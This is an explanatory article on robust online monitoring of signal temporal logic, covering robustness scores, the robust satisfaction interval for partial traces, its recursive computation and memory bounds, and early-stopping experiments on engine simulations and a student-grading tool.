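# Robust online monitoring of signal temporal logic (Deshmukh, Donzé, Ghosh, Jin, Juniwal and Seshia)

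## Timed requirements and the problem of an unfinished run

Robust online monitoring of signal temporal logic is a method for checking a system against a timed requirement while the system is still running. An engine controller or a drone produces a stream of measurements. The requirement specifies what those measurements must do and by when, and a monitor is a program that compares the two. Many monitors need the complete record to compute a score. At every new measurement, this one computes the range of scores that the finished run could still receive.

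*Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues, 2015) first described the method. Jyotirmoy Deshmukh and Xiaoqing Jin worked at the Toyota Technical Center, and Alexandre Donzé, Shromona Ghosh, Garvit Juniwal and Sanjit Seshia at the University of California, Berkeley. They posted the paper on arXiv in June 2015, presented it at the Runtime Verification conference that year, and published a longer version under the same title in the journal *Formal Methods in System Design* in 2017. Deshmukh moved to the University of Southern California in August 2017, according to his ScholarLink biography. The USC School of Advanced Computing's *Faculty Directory* now lists him as an associate professor of computer science and of electrical and computer engineering.

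### Writing a requirement down

A signal is a quantity that varies over time, such as the gap in metres between a car and the car ahead. A monitor receives only timed samples of the signal, and Deshmukh and colleagues treat it as constant between samples. Suppose an engineer requires that whenever the gap is under 10 metres during the first 3 seconds, a driver-assistance system must open it to more than 15 metres within 2 seconds.

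*Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* (Maler and Ničković, 2004) introduced signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for sentences of this kind. STL builds on two older logics. Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes the order in which true-or-false facts occur, and metric temporal logic (MTL) adds time limits. STL adds comparisons between real numbers. A later paper by Maler and Ničković gives an example from circuit design in which, after a trigger rises, the size of a signal must drop below 1 within 600 time units and stay there for at least 300.

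The smallest STL formula is a predicate, f(x) > 0, where f turns the current value of the signal into a number. "The gap d exceeds 15 metres" becomes d − 15 > 0. Larger formulas come from a handful of operators:

- not φ, and φ and ψ, with their ordinary meanings;
- always(a, b) φ: φ holds at every moment from a to b seconds from now;
- eventually(a, b) φ: φ holds at some moment in that window;
- φ until(a, b) ψ: ψ holds at some moment in that window, and φ holds from now up to that moment.

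The literature writes these as ¬, ∧, □, ◇ and U. (The 2017 version also lists "release", the mirror image of "until".) "Or" needs no rule of its own, because "φ or ψ" means "not (not φ and not ψ)", and "if φ then ψ" means "not φ, or ψ". The requirement on the gap then reads

always(0, 3) ( not (10 − d > 0) or eventually(0, 2) (d − 15 > 0) ).

Deshmukh and colleagues use a formula of this form, with two signals instead of one, as their running example. Deciding whether it holds can take 5 seconds of data, because a car that comes too close at second 3 has until second 5 to recover. These 5 seconds are the formula's horizon.

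### Scoring a complete run

A pass-or-fail verdict doesn't show how close a signal came to the opposite verdict. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, drew two signals that both meet the rule "if the value drops below −10, it must rise above 10 within 2 time units". One meets it so narrowly that a little added noise makes it fail. They proposed measuring the largest disturbance that a signal can tolerate before its verdict changes. Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, defined the version for STL that Deshmukh and colleagues build on. The resulting number, called the signal's robustness, is positive if the signal satisfies the requirement and negative if it violates it.

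The definition follows the structure of the formula. Write ρ(φ, x, t) for the robustness of formula φ on signal x at time t. Then:

- ρ(f(x) > 0, x, t) = f(x(t));
- ρ(not φ, x, t) = −ρ(φ, x, t);
- ρ(φ and ψ, x, t) = the smaller of ρ(φ, x, t) and ρ(ψ, x, t);
- ρ(always(a, b) φ, x, t) = the minimum of ρ(φ, x, t′) over all t′ from t + a to t + b;
- ρ(eventually(a, b) φ, x, t) = the maximum of ρ(φ, x, t′) over the same window;
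- ρ(φ until(a, b) ψ, x, t) = the maximum, over t′ in that window, of the smaller of two numbers: ρ(ψ, x, t′), and the minimum of ρ(φ, x, t″) over t″ from t to t′.

"And" takes the minimum robustness of its parts, and "always" takes the minimum over the moments it covers, because all of them must satisfy the requirement. "Eventually" takes the maximum, because one moment is enough. "Or" also takes the maximum, which is computed by changing the sign of each part, taking the minimum, and changing the sign of the result. The score of the whole run is its robustness at time 0.

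In an example drive, the gap is sampled once a second from second 0 to second 5 and measures 18, 13, 9, 11, 17 and 20 metres. The outer "always" covers seconds 0 to 3.

| Second | Gap | "Not under 10 m": d − 10 | "Above 15 m within 2 s": best d − 15 | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| 1 | 13 | 3 | −2 | 3 |
| 2 | 9 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 11 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The minimum of the last column is 2, so the drive passes with a robustness of 2 metres. That minimum comes from second 2, when the car is too close. The drive still passes because the reading at second 4 is 17 metres, which is 2 above the 15-metre mark. If that reading had been 14, the drive would have failed.

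The score depends on the scale of f, so writing d > 15 as 2(d − 15) > 0 doubles that part of the score even though the condition is the same. The score can also underestimate the true tolerance. Fainekos and Pappas proved that any signal which stays closer to the original than the score gets the same verdict, but the real margin can be larger. For instance, the requirement "d > 10 or not d > 10" can never fail, yet the rules above give it a score of only |d − 10|. Deshmukh and colleagues count a score of exactly zero as a pass, although a predicate written with ">" is then strictly false. The survey *Specification-Based Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bartocci, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2018) ties the verdict to the sign only where the score is not zero.

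### Monitoring after the run and during it

All of this assumes that the run is over, as it is for an offline monitor, which computes the score from a recorded trace. This can be done quickly. The survey by Bartocci and colleagues gives an algorithm whose running time is proportional to the number of samples, for both scores and plain verdicts. But parts of that algorithm run backwards, so they cannot start until the run has ended. For an "eventually" without a time limit, the algorithm starts at the last sample and works towards the first, keeping at each step the larger of the current sample and the value computed at the previous step.

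Deshmukh and colleagues point to two settings where this rules out the offline approach. The first is a monitor inside the product itself, which has to detect faults as they occur. Embedded computers also have little memory, and an offline monitor has to store the entire trace. The second is simulation. Engineers test control software on numerical models, and one simulation may take minutes or hours. If the simulated car breaks a safety rule early on, it would be better to stop there than to waste the rest of the computation.

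An online monitor works while samples are still arriving. Deshmukh and colleagues say a good one should give intermediate estimates from a partial trace (the part of the signal observed so far), store as little data as possible, and run fast enough for real time. The last two are engineering problems, but the first raises a question of meaning, because robustness is undefined when samples are missing. After second 2 of the example drive, the monitor has distance readings of 18, 13 and 9 metres. The car is too close and has two seconds left to recover, so the formula's robustness depends on readings that do not exist yet.

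### Three ways to treat doubt

Hardware designers had met the same question earlier, in tests that stop before every requirement can be decided. In 2003, *Reasoning with Temporal Logic on Truncated Paths*, by Eisner, Fisman and colleagues, distinguished three views of how to evaluate an LTL formula on the record of such a test. When there is doubt, the weak view returns "true" and the strong view returns "false". The neutral view requires as much evidence as one can reasonably expect from a finite record, which in practice means treating the record as complete. The paper's two test cases are "eventually p" on a record where p has not yet occurred, and "always q" on a record where q has held throughout.

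| View | "Eventually p", p not yet seen | "Always q", q true so far |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | true | true |
| Neutral | false | true |
| Strong | false | false |

Eisner and colleagues recommend the strong view for a test that should run until it has confirmed the correct output. The weak view suits a checker that looks for protocol errors while another test runs, since it should not report a design error just because that test was short.

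At second 2 of the drive, the weak view gives "true" and the strong view gives "false", but neither verdict gives any information about the car. The neutral view does respond to the data, but its verdict switches back and forth. It is "true" at second 1, when the gap has never been under 10 metres. It is "false" at seconds 2 and 3, when the gap has fallen to 9 metres and no reading above 15 has followed, and "true" again at second 4. A system that acted on the neutral verdict would have raised an alarm over a drive that met its requirement.

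Deshmukh and colleagues restate the views in terms of completions, which are the full signals that begin with the given partial trace. A requirement holds weakly if some completion satisfies it, and strongly if every completion does. This is tidier than the original and slightly different from it. In the semantics of Eisner and colleagues, a record that stops after one step weakly satisfies both "p holds two steps from now" and its negation, so it also weakly satisfies their conjunction, a contradiction that no completion could satisfy. Eisner and colleagues knew of the alternative definition, based on whether a satisfying continuation exists, and they cite a result that checking a model of a system against it takes much more computation.

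A verdict of true, false or "undecided" also omits what makes robustness useful, a measure of how strongly a run satisfies or violates the requirement. Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2014), in *On-Line Monitoring for Temporal Logic Robustness*, give the example of an unmanned aircraft that must reach 600 feet within 5 minutes of a take-off command. With a minute left, an aircraft 10 feet short is less worrying than one 100 feet short, and a supervisor deciding whether to intervene needs to know how far short it is.

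### Guessing the rest of the trace

Dokhanchi and colleagues compute a robustness score for MTL formulas during the run by using a forecast of the samples that have not yet arrived. At each step, the monitored system supplies its current state and a forecast of its states up to the horizon of the formula. The monitor appends the forecast to the observed samples and computes an ordinary robustness score. It keeps a table with one row for each part of the formula and one column for each relevant time step, and refills the table as each sample arrives. Memory use is bounded, but the time per step grows with the square of the horizon in the worst case. In their tests, each step took between 2 and 10 milliseconds for formulas reaching 1,000 samples ahead, and between 189 and 684 milliseconds for formulas reaching 10,000 samples ahead.

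The quality of the score depends on the forecast, as the engine experiment in the same paper shows. The team attached the monitor to a detailed simulation of a four-cylinder engine and checked that whenever the air-to-fuel ratio left its permitted band, it returned within a second and stayed inside for another second. They used no predictor. Without any samples after the present one, the requirement reduces to "the ratio is inside its band now", and at about 4 seconds the monitor reported a violation that had not happened. The neutral view produces the same flicker, but without a numerical score.

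Their remedy was to restate the requirement in terms of the past, so that if the ratio is out of bounds now, it must have been settled for at least one second within the last two. That version raised no false alarm on the same run. Researchers still use this approach. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) restricts its requirements to past-time formulas on the grounds that they need no prediction. A related technique, "pastification", mechanically rewrites future operators as past ones and delays the verdict to match. For the example drive, a monitor of this kind would give no verdict until second 5, even if the car had missed its deadline at second 4 and no later reading could change the result.

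Deshmukh and colleagues object to the predictor in principle, writing that while data are missing, the estimated value "cannot be formally trusted". At second 2 of the example drive, a predictor that assumes the gap will stay at 9 metres yields a score of −1, a violation, while one that correctly predicts 11, 17 and 20 metres yields +2. The observed samples are identical, and neither score distinguishes what the monitor has measured from what the predictor has supplied. *Online Monitoring of Spatio-Temporal Properties for Imprecise Signals* (2021) also notes that one has to trust the forecast, because it is not the value the system will really produce.

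Forecasts are still useful despite this objection. Dokhanchi and colleagues offered their score only as an estimate of likely behaviour, and a good model of how fast an aircraft climbs adds information that the altitude readings alone lack. But a negative score from a predictor does not prove failure, nor does a positive one prove safety. An engineer who wants to abort a simulation and record a definite result needs a statement that holds however the run might continue. Deshmukh and colleagues therefore replaced the single predicted score with the full range of scores that the possible completions allow, which they named the robust satisfaction interval.

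## The interval of scores still possible

After second 2 of the example drive, the readings of 18, 13 and 9 metres have infinitely many completions, or full signals that begin with them: the gap may recover to 20 metres, close to zero, or do anything in between. Each completion has an ordinary robustness score. Deshmukh and colleagues define the robust satisfaction interval (RoSI) as the range from the lowest of these scores to the highest:

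"Robust online monitoring of signal temporal logic" defines the robust satisfaction interval of a formula φ at time t, given a partial trace x, as RoSI(φ, x, t) = [ inf ρ(φ, y, t), sup ρ(φ, y, t) ], where ρ is the robustness score and y ranges over all completions of x.

(The infimum and supremum, inf and sup, stand in for the minimum and maximum in case no completion reaches the extreme value exactly.)

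Suppose the distance sensor covers 0 to 100 metres. After second 2, the RoSI of the drive is [−10, 8]. The upper bound comes from second 0, when the gap was 8 metres above the 10-metre mark. The score is a minimum over seconds 0 to 3, so no later reading can raise it above 8. The lower bound is reached if the gap is zero from second 3 onwards. The two predictors in the previous section gave −1 and +2, both inside this interval. The reading of 11 metres at second 3 narrows the interval to [−1, 3], and the reading of 17 metres at second 4 narrows it to [2, 2], so the final score is known one second before the end of the horizon.

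Some of these completions are physically impossible, such as a car dropping back from 9 metres to 100 in one second. They still count because the definition ignores how cars move. This makes the interval wider than it could be, but the guarantee holds without a model of the car.

The method needs limits on the values that the signal can take. Deshmukh and colleagues (2017) assume such limits on the grounds that physical quantities stay within bounds or that instruments have a limited range. Overly generous limits widen the interval, and if the real signal can exceed the limits, the interval is no longer guaranteed to contain the final score. Even without limits, one end of the interval can be useful. *MSTLO* (Thomsen, Madsen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the monitoring library of the same name, gives an example in which a temperature must stay below a maximum for 5 seconds. The first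 reading is 5.5 above the maximum, and the library returns an interval from minus infinity to −5.5. This shows that the requirement has already failed, though the size of the failure is not yet known.

### Computing the two bounds

Nobody can go through infinitely many completions one at a time. Deshmukh and colleagues instead compute an interval for each part of the formula and combine the parts, just as one does for robustness. If φ has the interval [a, b] and ψ has [c, d], the rules are:

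- f(x) > 0, at a time the monitor has observed: the single point [f(x(t)), f(x(t))];
- f(x) > 0, at a time it has not observed: the lowest and highest values that f can take over the range of the signal;
- not φ: [−b, −a];
- φ and ψ: [min(a, c), min(b, d)];
- φ or ψ: [max(a, c), max(b, d)];
- always φ: the minimum of the lower bounds and the minimum of the upper bounds over the window;
- eventually φ: the maximum of the lower bounds and the maximum of the upper bounds over the window.

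"Until" combines these operations in the same order as its robustness formula does.

An example is the requirement always(0, 2) eventually(0, 1) (x > 0), for a signal x whose samples arrive once a second and lie between −10 and 10. At each of the seconds 0, 1 and 2, either the current sample or the next one must be positive. The inner score is the larger of these two samples, and the outer score is the smallest of the three inner scores. The horizon is 3 seconds, and the samples are 4, −2, −3 and 5.

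| Second | New sample | Seconds 0 and 1 | Seconds 1 and 2 | Seconds 2 and 3 | RoSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | [4, 10] | [−10, 10] | [−10, 10] | [−10, 10] |
| 1 | −2 | [4, 4] | [−2, 10] | [−10, 10] | [−10, 4] |
| 2 | −3 | [4, 4] | [−2, −2] | [−3, 10] | [−3, −2] |
| 3 | 5 | [4, 4] | [−2, −2] | [5, 5] | [−2, −2] |

At second 2 the monitor has received two negative samples in a row, so the upper bound is −2 and the violation is certain one second before the horizon. The last sample only determines whether the final score is −2 or lower, down to −3. An engineer can stop the simulation at second 2 if a verdict is enough, but has to run it to second 3 to get the exact score.

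The signs of the bounds give the verdict. If the upper bound is negative, every completion violates the requirement. If the lower bound is positive, every completion satisfies it. If zero lies between them, the run is undecided. The weak view from the previous section is false exactly when the upper bound is negative, and the strong view is true exactly when the lower bound is positive, so two numbers contain both verdicts. At second 1 of the example, the weak view is true and the strong view is false; at second 2 both are false. (A lower bound of exactly zero is an awkward case. Deshmukh and colleagues count a score of zero as a pass, so every completion passes, but their rule for the strong view still asks for a positive number.)

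An undecided interval gives more information than the verdict "undecided" alone. At second 1, [−10, 4] already rules out any final score above 4. Each new sample excludes some completions and adds none, so the interval can shrink or stay the same but never grow. The same property causes masking when a monitor guards a system over a long run.

### Where the recursion is too cautious

The RoSI is defined in terms of completions, while the recursion uses only the parts of a formula. Lemma 1 states that the recursion yields the RoSI for any STL formula. In 2015 Deshmukh and colleagues noted that the lemma "can be proved by induction" but omitted the proof, which the 2017 version includes. The induction shows that if the computed interval for each part of a formula contains the score of every completion, so does the interval for the whole formula. The interval is therefore wide enough, but the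 definition also requires it to be no wider than necessary, which the printed proof doesn't address.

The computed interval can be wider than the true range of scores. The following counterexample appears in neither version of the paper. Let x lie between −1 and 1, and consider "x > 0.5 or x < 0.7" at a time that the monitor has not yet observed. The first part scores x − 0.5, with the interval [−1.5, 0.5], and the second scores 0.7 − x, with the interval [−0.3, 1.7]. The rule for "or" gives [−0.3, 1.7]. But every number is above 0.5 or below 0.7, and the lowest possible score is 0.1, at x = 0.6, so the true range is [0.1, 1.7]. The recursion combines the lowest score of the first part, at x = −1, with the lowest score of the second, at x = 1, although x cannot have both values at once.

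In this example, the computed interval includes zero, so it gives no verdict, although the true interval is entirely positive. This kind of error can delay a verdict but can't make it wrong, because the computed interval contains every possible score. If the whole interval is on one side of zero, every possible score is too. The delay ends by the horizon, when every sample is known exactly and the recursion computes ordinary robustness.

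A late "violated" verdict is the more serious case. A run's remaining obligations can contradict each other, for example by requiring both x > 0.7 and x < 0.5 at the same future moment. The true upper bound in this example is −0.1, but the recursion gives +0.3, so the simulation continues even though it can no longer pass.

In the true-or-false semantics of Eisner and colleagues, a contradiction can hold weakly on a short record for the same reason, so the recursion is closer to their original views than the completion-based restatement is. A monitor of this structural kind can also need different partial records to settle two formulas with the same meaning, and *On the Expressiveness and Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic* (2018) gives examples.

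Many ordinary requirements are unaffected by the gap in the lemma. Suppose every predicate's score rises with the signal once negations have been moved inward to the predicates. Then the completion with the lowest possible future values attains the lower bound in every part of the formula at once, and the one with the highest values attains the upper bound. This is true of the drive example, because d − 10 and d − 15 both rise with d. It is also true of the four-sample example and, after flipping the sign of a signal where necessary, the paper's example requirements, so none of them would have exposed the gap.

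The recursion's upper bound can be too high when a formula requires one signal to be above one value and below another. Suppose the formula requires "x > 0.7 and x < 1.3" at a future time, and x can be anywhere between 0 and 2. The recursion gives an upper bound of 1.3, but the best achievable score is 0.3, at x = 1. Writing the condition as one predicate, 0.3 − |x − 1| > 0, makes the bound exact.

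Baird, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023) describe the same loss for imprecise measurements in *Interval Signal Temporal Logic from Natural Inclusion Functions*. They apply the same minimum and maximum rules to signals known only to within an interval, and prove that the resulting interval contains every possible score. It is generally not the smallest such interval, but they show that it is the smallest for formulas without negation whose predicates never decrease as the signal rises.

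They also measured the loss in a simulation of a controlled object that had to move in and out of a band between 0.7 and 1.3. The recursion was exact at 107 of the 119 time steps and at most 10 per cent too wide at 116. It took 1.4 milliseconds per step on average, while an optimiser that searched for the exact interval took 15. But the only uncertainty in the test was a disturbance of at most 0.001 at each step. In a partial trace, each missing sample can lie anywhere in the full range, so the loss could well be larger.

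Finkbeiner, Fränzle and colleagues (2026), in *Stream-based Online and Offline Monitoring under Measurement Noise*, call this the aliasing or dependency problem. Their simplest example is x − x, which is always zero, but which interval arithmetic evaluates to [−20, 20] if x lies between −10 and 10. They represent the unknown error as a symbol, so that it cancels in expressions such as x − x. The number of symbols can grow without limit as the run continues, but for a broad class of specifications they can merge the symbols and keep memory constant.

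*Efficient Runtime Verification of Real-Time Systems under Parametric Communication Delays* (2024) describes monitors that compute robustness part by part as "sound and computationally efficient, yet incomplete". It adds that monitors guaranteed to give a verdict as soon as the data determine one are a recent development. The quoted description also fits the RoSI recursion, and giving up completeness for efficiency is sensible for most purposes.

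### Requirements without a time limit

Every formula so far has had a horizon, but engineers also write requirements without one, such as "always eventually x > 0", which means that x must keep returning to positive values forever. No partial trace restricts the score of this formula. If x stays at −10 from now on, the score is −10, and if x stays at 10, the score is 10, whatever happened before. In the 2017 version, Deshmukh and colleagues observe that the RoSI is always the full range for a large class of such formulas, including "always (if φ then eventually ψ)", the usual way to require that every request gets a response.

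The interval is more informative for some formulas with no time limit. For plain "always x > 0", the upper bound on the score is the lowest sample of x so far, so the monitor can detect a violation but can never confirm that the formula holds.

The 2015 version did not address this difficulty. In it, Deshmukh and colleagues gave rules for monitoring certain formulas without time limits while storing at most two values. These formulas included "always φ", "φ until ψ", "always eventually φ" and "always (φ or eventually ψ)". A second theorem allowed φ and ψ to have time limits, with memory proportional to the number of samples that fit into the longest one. The printed rule for "until" contains an error that lets one low value of ψ permanently lower the stored minimum of φ, but the pseudocode later in the paper is correct. They called the result interval robustness, but the minima and maxima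 in these rules cover only the samples up to the newest one and ignore possible completions. For "always eventually", the rule returns a single number, although their definition requires the full range.

The 2017 version calls this number nominal robustness. It is a numerical form of the neutral view, defined in the same way as ordinary robustness except that every window ends at the latest sample.

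For "always eventually x > 0", the nominal score after samples x₀ to xₙ is

min over i from 0 to n of ( max of xᵢ, …, xₙ ).

The last of these maxima covers only xₙ. All the others also include xₙ, so none can be smaller. The minimum is therefore xₙ, and the monitor doesn't have to store anything. For the samples 4, −2, −3 and 5, the nominal score is 4, then −2, then −3, then 5.

"Always (x > 0 or eventually y > 0)" needs one stored value. Read x > 0 as "no request is open" and y > 0 as "an answer has arrived". Let T be the score so far, which is the minimum over all past moments i of the larger of xᵢ and the best y from i onwards. When a new pair (x, y) arrives, y joins the window of every past moment, so the minimum over those moments becomes max(T, y). The new moment contributes max(x, y). The smaller of these two is

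new T = min( max(T, y), max(x, y) ) = max( y, min(x, T) ).

With the pairs (3, −5), (−2, −4), (1, 6) and (2, −1), T starts at 3, drops to −2 when a request opens, rises to 6 when the answer comes, and then falls to 2. The monitor stores only this one number, however many samples it reads.

### What the memory theorem guarantees

Deshmukh and colleagues generalise this to every formula built from unlimited operators, with all negations moved down to the predicates. They show that the nominal score always has the form

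max( α, min(β₁, S₁), …, min(βₖ, Sₖ) ),

where α and the β's depend only on the newest sample, and each S is a stored summary of the earlier ones. The number of summaries depends on the formula and not on the length of the trace. This is the memory theorem. Its wording refers to the RoSI, but the proof deals with nominal robustness throughout.

The number of summaries can still be large. "Or" adds the counts of its two parts, "eventually" leaves the count unchanged, and "and" roughly multiplies the counts. "Always" needs one summary for each non-empty subset of the k summaries of its part, or 2ᵏ − 1 in total, and the count for "until" also grows exponentially. For example, "always (p or q or r)" needs seven stored values, and nesting it inside "always (s or …)" raises the number to 255. *Robust online monitoring of signal temporal logic* describes the growth as exponential in the size of the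 formula, but its counts allow faster growth, since each further nested "always" puts the previous count into an exponent.

These are upper bounds, and they are often loose. "Always (p or q or r)" needs only one stored value, the running minimum of the largest of the three scores. For the request-and-answer formula, the general method gives two stored values, which can be reduced by hand to the single T.

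The paper only sketches the extension to formulas that mix limited and unlimited operators. The extension uses an earlier result to rewrite a formula so that no unlimited operator sits inside a limited one. The monitor then keeps summaries of the distant past and detailed records of the recent past. The detailed records stay finite because there is a known minimum time between samples.

Even when a nominal score can be computed with bounded memory, it doesn't limit what later scores can be. For "always eventually x > 0", a score of 5 means that the latest sample was 5, and the next sample may bring the score to −10. The same is true of the time-limited example from earlier, where the nominal scores are 4, −2, −3 and −2. A positive sample at second 2 would have removed the apparent violation at second 1, and the RoSI of [−10, 4] correctly leaves the verdict open. A nominal score can change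 sign any number of times, so it can't justify aborting a simulation or declaring a system safe.

A monitor that doesn't compute a score can give definite verdicts in bounded memory. The monitor in *On the Expressiveness and Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic* handles arbitrary nestings of operators with and without time limits, and returns true or false once the record determines whether the formula holds. No finite record can determine this for "always eventually", so the monitor never returns a verdict on it. Thomsen and colleagues leave nominal robustness to future work and accept only operators with a time limit, arguing that a sufficiently long limit is enough in practice. Adding a limit changes the requirement, but usually improves it, because a finite record can prove that a system missed the deadline in "always answer within a minute".

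## Computing the interval as data arrive, and what it costs

The simplest online monitor reruns the whole recursion each time a sample arrives. Almost all of that work repeats the previous step, and the amount repeated grows as the run gets longer. Deshmukh and colleagues instead store the intermediate intervals and update only those that depend on the new sample. Their algorithm covers formulas in which every operator has a time limit.

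### A queue for every part of the formula

The monitor keeps the formula in memory as a syntax tree, with one node for each operator and each predicate. In the four-sample example, always(0, 2) eventually(0, 1) (x > 0), "always" is the root, "eventually" is its child, and the predicate x > 0 is the leaf.

Each node has its own horizon, the stretch of time over which the monitor needs that node's score. The monitor computes the horizons from the root down. The root's horizon is just time 0, because the score of a run is its robustness at time 0. If an operator has a window from a to b seconds, the monitor adds a to the start of the operator's horizon and b to the end to get the horizon of the nodes directly below it. Nodes directly below "not", "and" or "or" have the same horizon as the operator. In the example, "eventually" has a horizon from 0 to 2 seconds and x > 0 has one from 0 to 3.

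Two leaves of the same formula can have different horizons. In the requirement on the gap between two cars, the test for "under 10 metres" uses readings from seconds 0 to 3, and the test for "above 15 metres" uses readings from seconds 0 to 5. The monitor therefore enters a reading from second 4 only at the "above 15 metres" leaf.

Every node also has a queue of intervals, which Deshmukh and colleagues call a worklist, covering the times in its horizon. When a sample arrives, the monitor replaces the leaf's entry for that time with a single point. It then moves up the tree, using the interval rules from the previous section to recompute each parent's queue from its children's queues. A parent needs no update if none of its children has changed.

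In the table below, a question mark stands for a sample that has not arrived, with the interval [−10, 10].

| New sample | Queue at x > 0 | Entries that change at "eventually" | Entry at "always" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4, ?, ?, ? | second 0: [4, 10] | [−10, 10] |
| −2 | 4, −2, ?, ? | second 0: [4, 4]; second 1: [−2, 10] | [−10, 4] |
| −3 | 4, −2, −3, ? | second 1: [−2, −2]; second 2: [−3, 10] | [−3, −2] |
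| 5 | 4, −2, −3, 5 | second 2: [5, 5] | [−2, −2] |

Each sample changes at most two entries in the middle queue. Once an interval has shrunk to a point, it can't change again, so the monitor can also skip such entries at the front of a queue.

The length of a queue depends on the horizon and the sampling rate, and the queue for an "and" or "or" can have as many entries as the queues for its two parts combined. The printed pseudocode never deletes an entry, so a leaf's queue ends up with every reading in its horizon. Deshmukh and colleagues object to the naive method partly because it stores the signal over the whole horizon, but the printed algorithm doesn't store much less and mainly saves computing time.

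### The largest value in a moving window

Operators with time windows account for most of the remaining computation. With one sample per second, evaluating eventually(0, 100) means finding the largest of 101 values every second, though consecutive windows share 100 of them. Lemire, in *Streaming Maximum-Minimum Filter Using No More than Three Comparisons per Element* (2006), showed how to avoid rescanning the window.

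If a window of three readings contains 9, 4 and 6, in that order, the method deletes the 4, which can never be the maximum because the 6 is larger and will stay in the window longer. The list of candidates is now 9, 6, and the maximum is always at the front. When the 9 leaves the window and a new reading of 3 arrives, the list becomes 6, 3. If the next reading is 8, the method deletes both the 6 and the 3, and the list contains only the 8.

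Each comparison either deletes a candidate or ends the search for candidates to delete. The method deletes each reading at most once and runs one search per new reading, so the total number of comparisons is at most twice the number of readings, regardless of the window's width. Lemire's full method finds both the maximum and the minimum with at most three comparisons per reading. Scanning a window of w readings takes 2w − 2 comparisons, or 1,998 for a window of 1,000. In his tests, the program processed a million random values in about 0.15 seconds at any window width.

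These limits are averages over a run. One high reading after a long decline can make the monitor delete a whole window of candidates in one step, which matters if it has a strict deadline for every sample.

Donzé, Ferrère and Maler (2013), in *Efficient Robust Monitoring for STL*, brought the method to offline robustness. Their samples can arrive at irregular times, so the window jumps to the next moment at which either a new sample enters or the front candidate leaves. They also proved that a time-limited "until" has the same score as a combination of simpler operators:

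φ until(a, b) ψ = eventually(a, b) ψ and always(0, a) (φ until ψ),

where the "until" on the right has no time limit. Deshmukh and colleagues leave "until" out of their pseudocode but report that they implemented it with this rewriting.

The online version needs two lists of candidates per operator, one for the lower bounds and one for the upper bounds. After the third sample of the example, the leaf's lower bounds are 4, −2, −3 and −10, and its upper bounds are 4, −2, −3 and 10. For the window from second 2 to second 3, the algorithm adds −10 after −3 in the lower-bound list and replaces −3 with 10 in the upper-bound list. The maxima are −3 and 10, which gives the interval [−3, 10] in the table.

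### Stopping simulations early

Deshmukh and colleagues built the algorithm into two tools, Breach and CPSGrader. Verimag's *Breach* page describes Breach as a toolbox for analysing simulations in Matlab and Simulink, which engineers use to model control systems. Its monitoring block reads signals from a running Simulink model and outputs the interval's two bounds. An engineer can set the block to stop the simulation once the interval is entirely positive, entirely negative or a single point. CPSGrader marks students' work in an online course.

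The 2017 version of the paper includes a single run of a fuel control model for a petrol engine. Whenever the air-to-fuel ratio strayed more than 0.1 from its target between seconds 10 and 30, the requirement was for it to return within 5 seconds. The horizon is 35 seconds, and Deshmukh and colleagues limited the robustness to between −0.5 and 0.5. The interval became positive shortly after second 30 and shrank to a single value at 33.5 seconds.

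Stopping the run as soon as the verdict was certain would have saved almost 5 of the 35 seconds (14 per cent), and waiting for the exact score would have saved 1.5 seconds (4 per cent). No run could pass this requirement much sooner, because until second 30 the ratio can still stray and fail to return. But the monitor can detect a violation as early as second 15.

For a larger test, Deshmukh and colleagues used an industrial model of the air system in a prototype diesel engine. The model has more than 3,000 blocks and takes five seconds to simulate one second of operation. The "overshoot" requirement was that a signal stay below a limit during a set period, and the "settling" requirement was that the signal settle within a set time after a large deviation. The limits are confidential. The team did 1,000 runs for each of three settings of the overshoot requirement and two of the settling requirement.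 Without early stopping, each setting took about 33.4 hours, or two minutes per run.

| Setting | Runs stopped early | Hours with online monitoring | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overshoot 1 | 801 | 26.2 | 21.6% |
| Overshoot 2 | 239 | 30.6 | 8.4% |
| Overshoot 3 | 0 | 33.4 | −0.2% |
| Settling 1 | 595 | 27.0 | 19.0% |
| Settling 2 | 417 | 30.6 | 8.3% |

The team chose the third overshoot setting so that the monitor had to follow every run to the end. They could therefore use it to measure the time monitoring takes, which was about 200 seconds over 33 hours.

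In the first row, the monitor stopped four runs in five but cut the time by only about a fifth, because a stopped run was, on average, already almost three quarters complete. The saving depends on how many runs reach an early verdict and how early they reach it, so the percentages depend as much on the engine and the chosen limits as on the algorithm.

Online monitoring gave earlier verdicts on student work. *CPSGrader* (Juniwal, Donzé and colleagues, 2014) describes a program that runs a student's control software on a simulated robot and, if the robot fails its task, suggests what may be wrong. According to the project's website, BerkeleyLearnVerify, 86 per cent of students called this debugging information crucial for solving the exercises. The grader originally ran each simulation to the end, which took 10 seconds for 60 seconds of robot time.

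Deshmukh and colleagues reran real submissions against nine formulas, each of which describes a typical fault. The formula "keep_bump", for instance, is

eventually(0, 60) always(0, 5) (the right or left bump sensor is on),

which is true of a robot that is stuck against an obstacle. Here a satisfied formula is bad news, and the grader can stop as soon as the lower bound is positive.

| Formula | Runs stopped early | Simulation, minutes | Time saved | Monitoring, seconds | Speed-up over naive monitor |
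|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| avoid_front | 466 of 1,776 | 296 → 258 | 13% | 9 | 61× |
| avoid_left | 471 of 1,778 | 296 → 246 | 17% | 30 | 45× |
| avoid_right | 583 of 1,778 | 296 → 226 | 24% | 30 | 45× |
| hill_climb1 | 19 of 1,777 | 395 → 394 | 0.3% | 11 | 84× |
| hill_climb2 | 176 of 1,556 | 259 → 238 | 8% | 7 | 60× |
| hill_climb3 | 124 of 1,556 | 259 → 248 | 4% | 7 | 57× |
| filter | 78 of 1,451 | 242 → 236 | 2% | 6 | 56× |
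| keep_bump | 468 of 1,775 | 296 → 240 | 19% | 268 | 45× |
| what_hill | 71 of 1,556 | 259 → 253 | 2% | 1,500 | 13× |

### Where the summary and the tables differ

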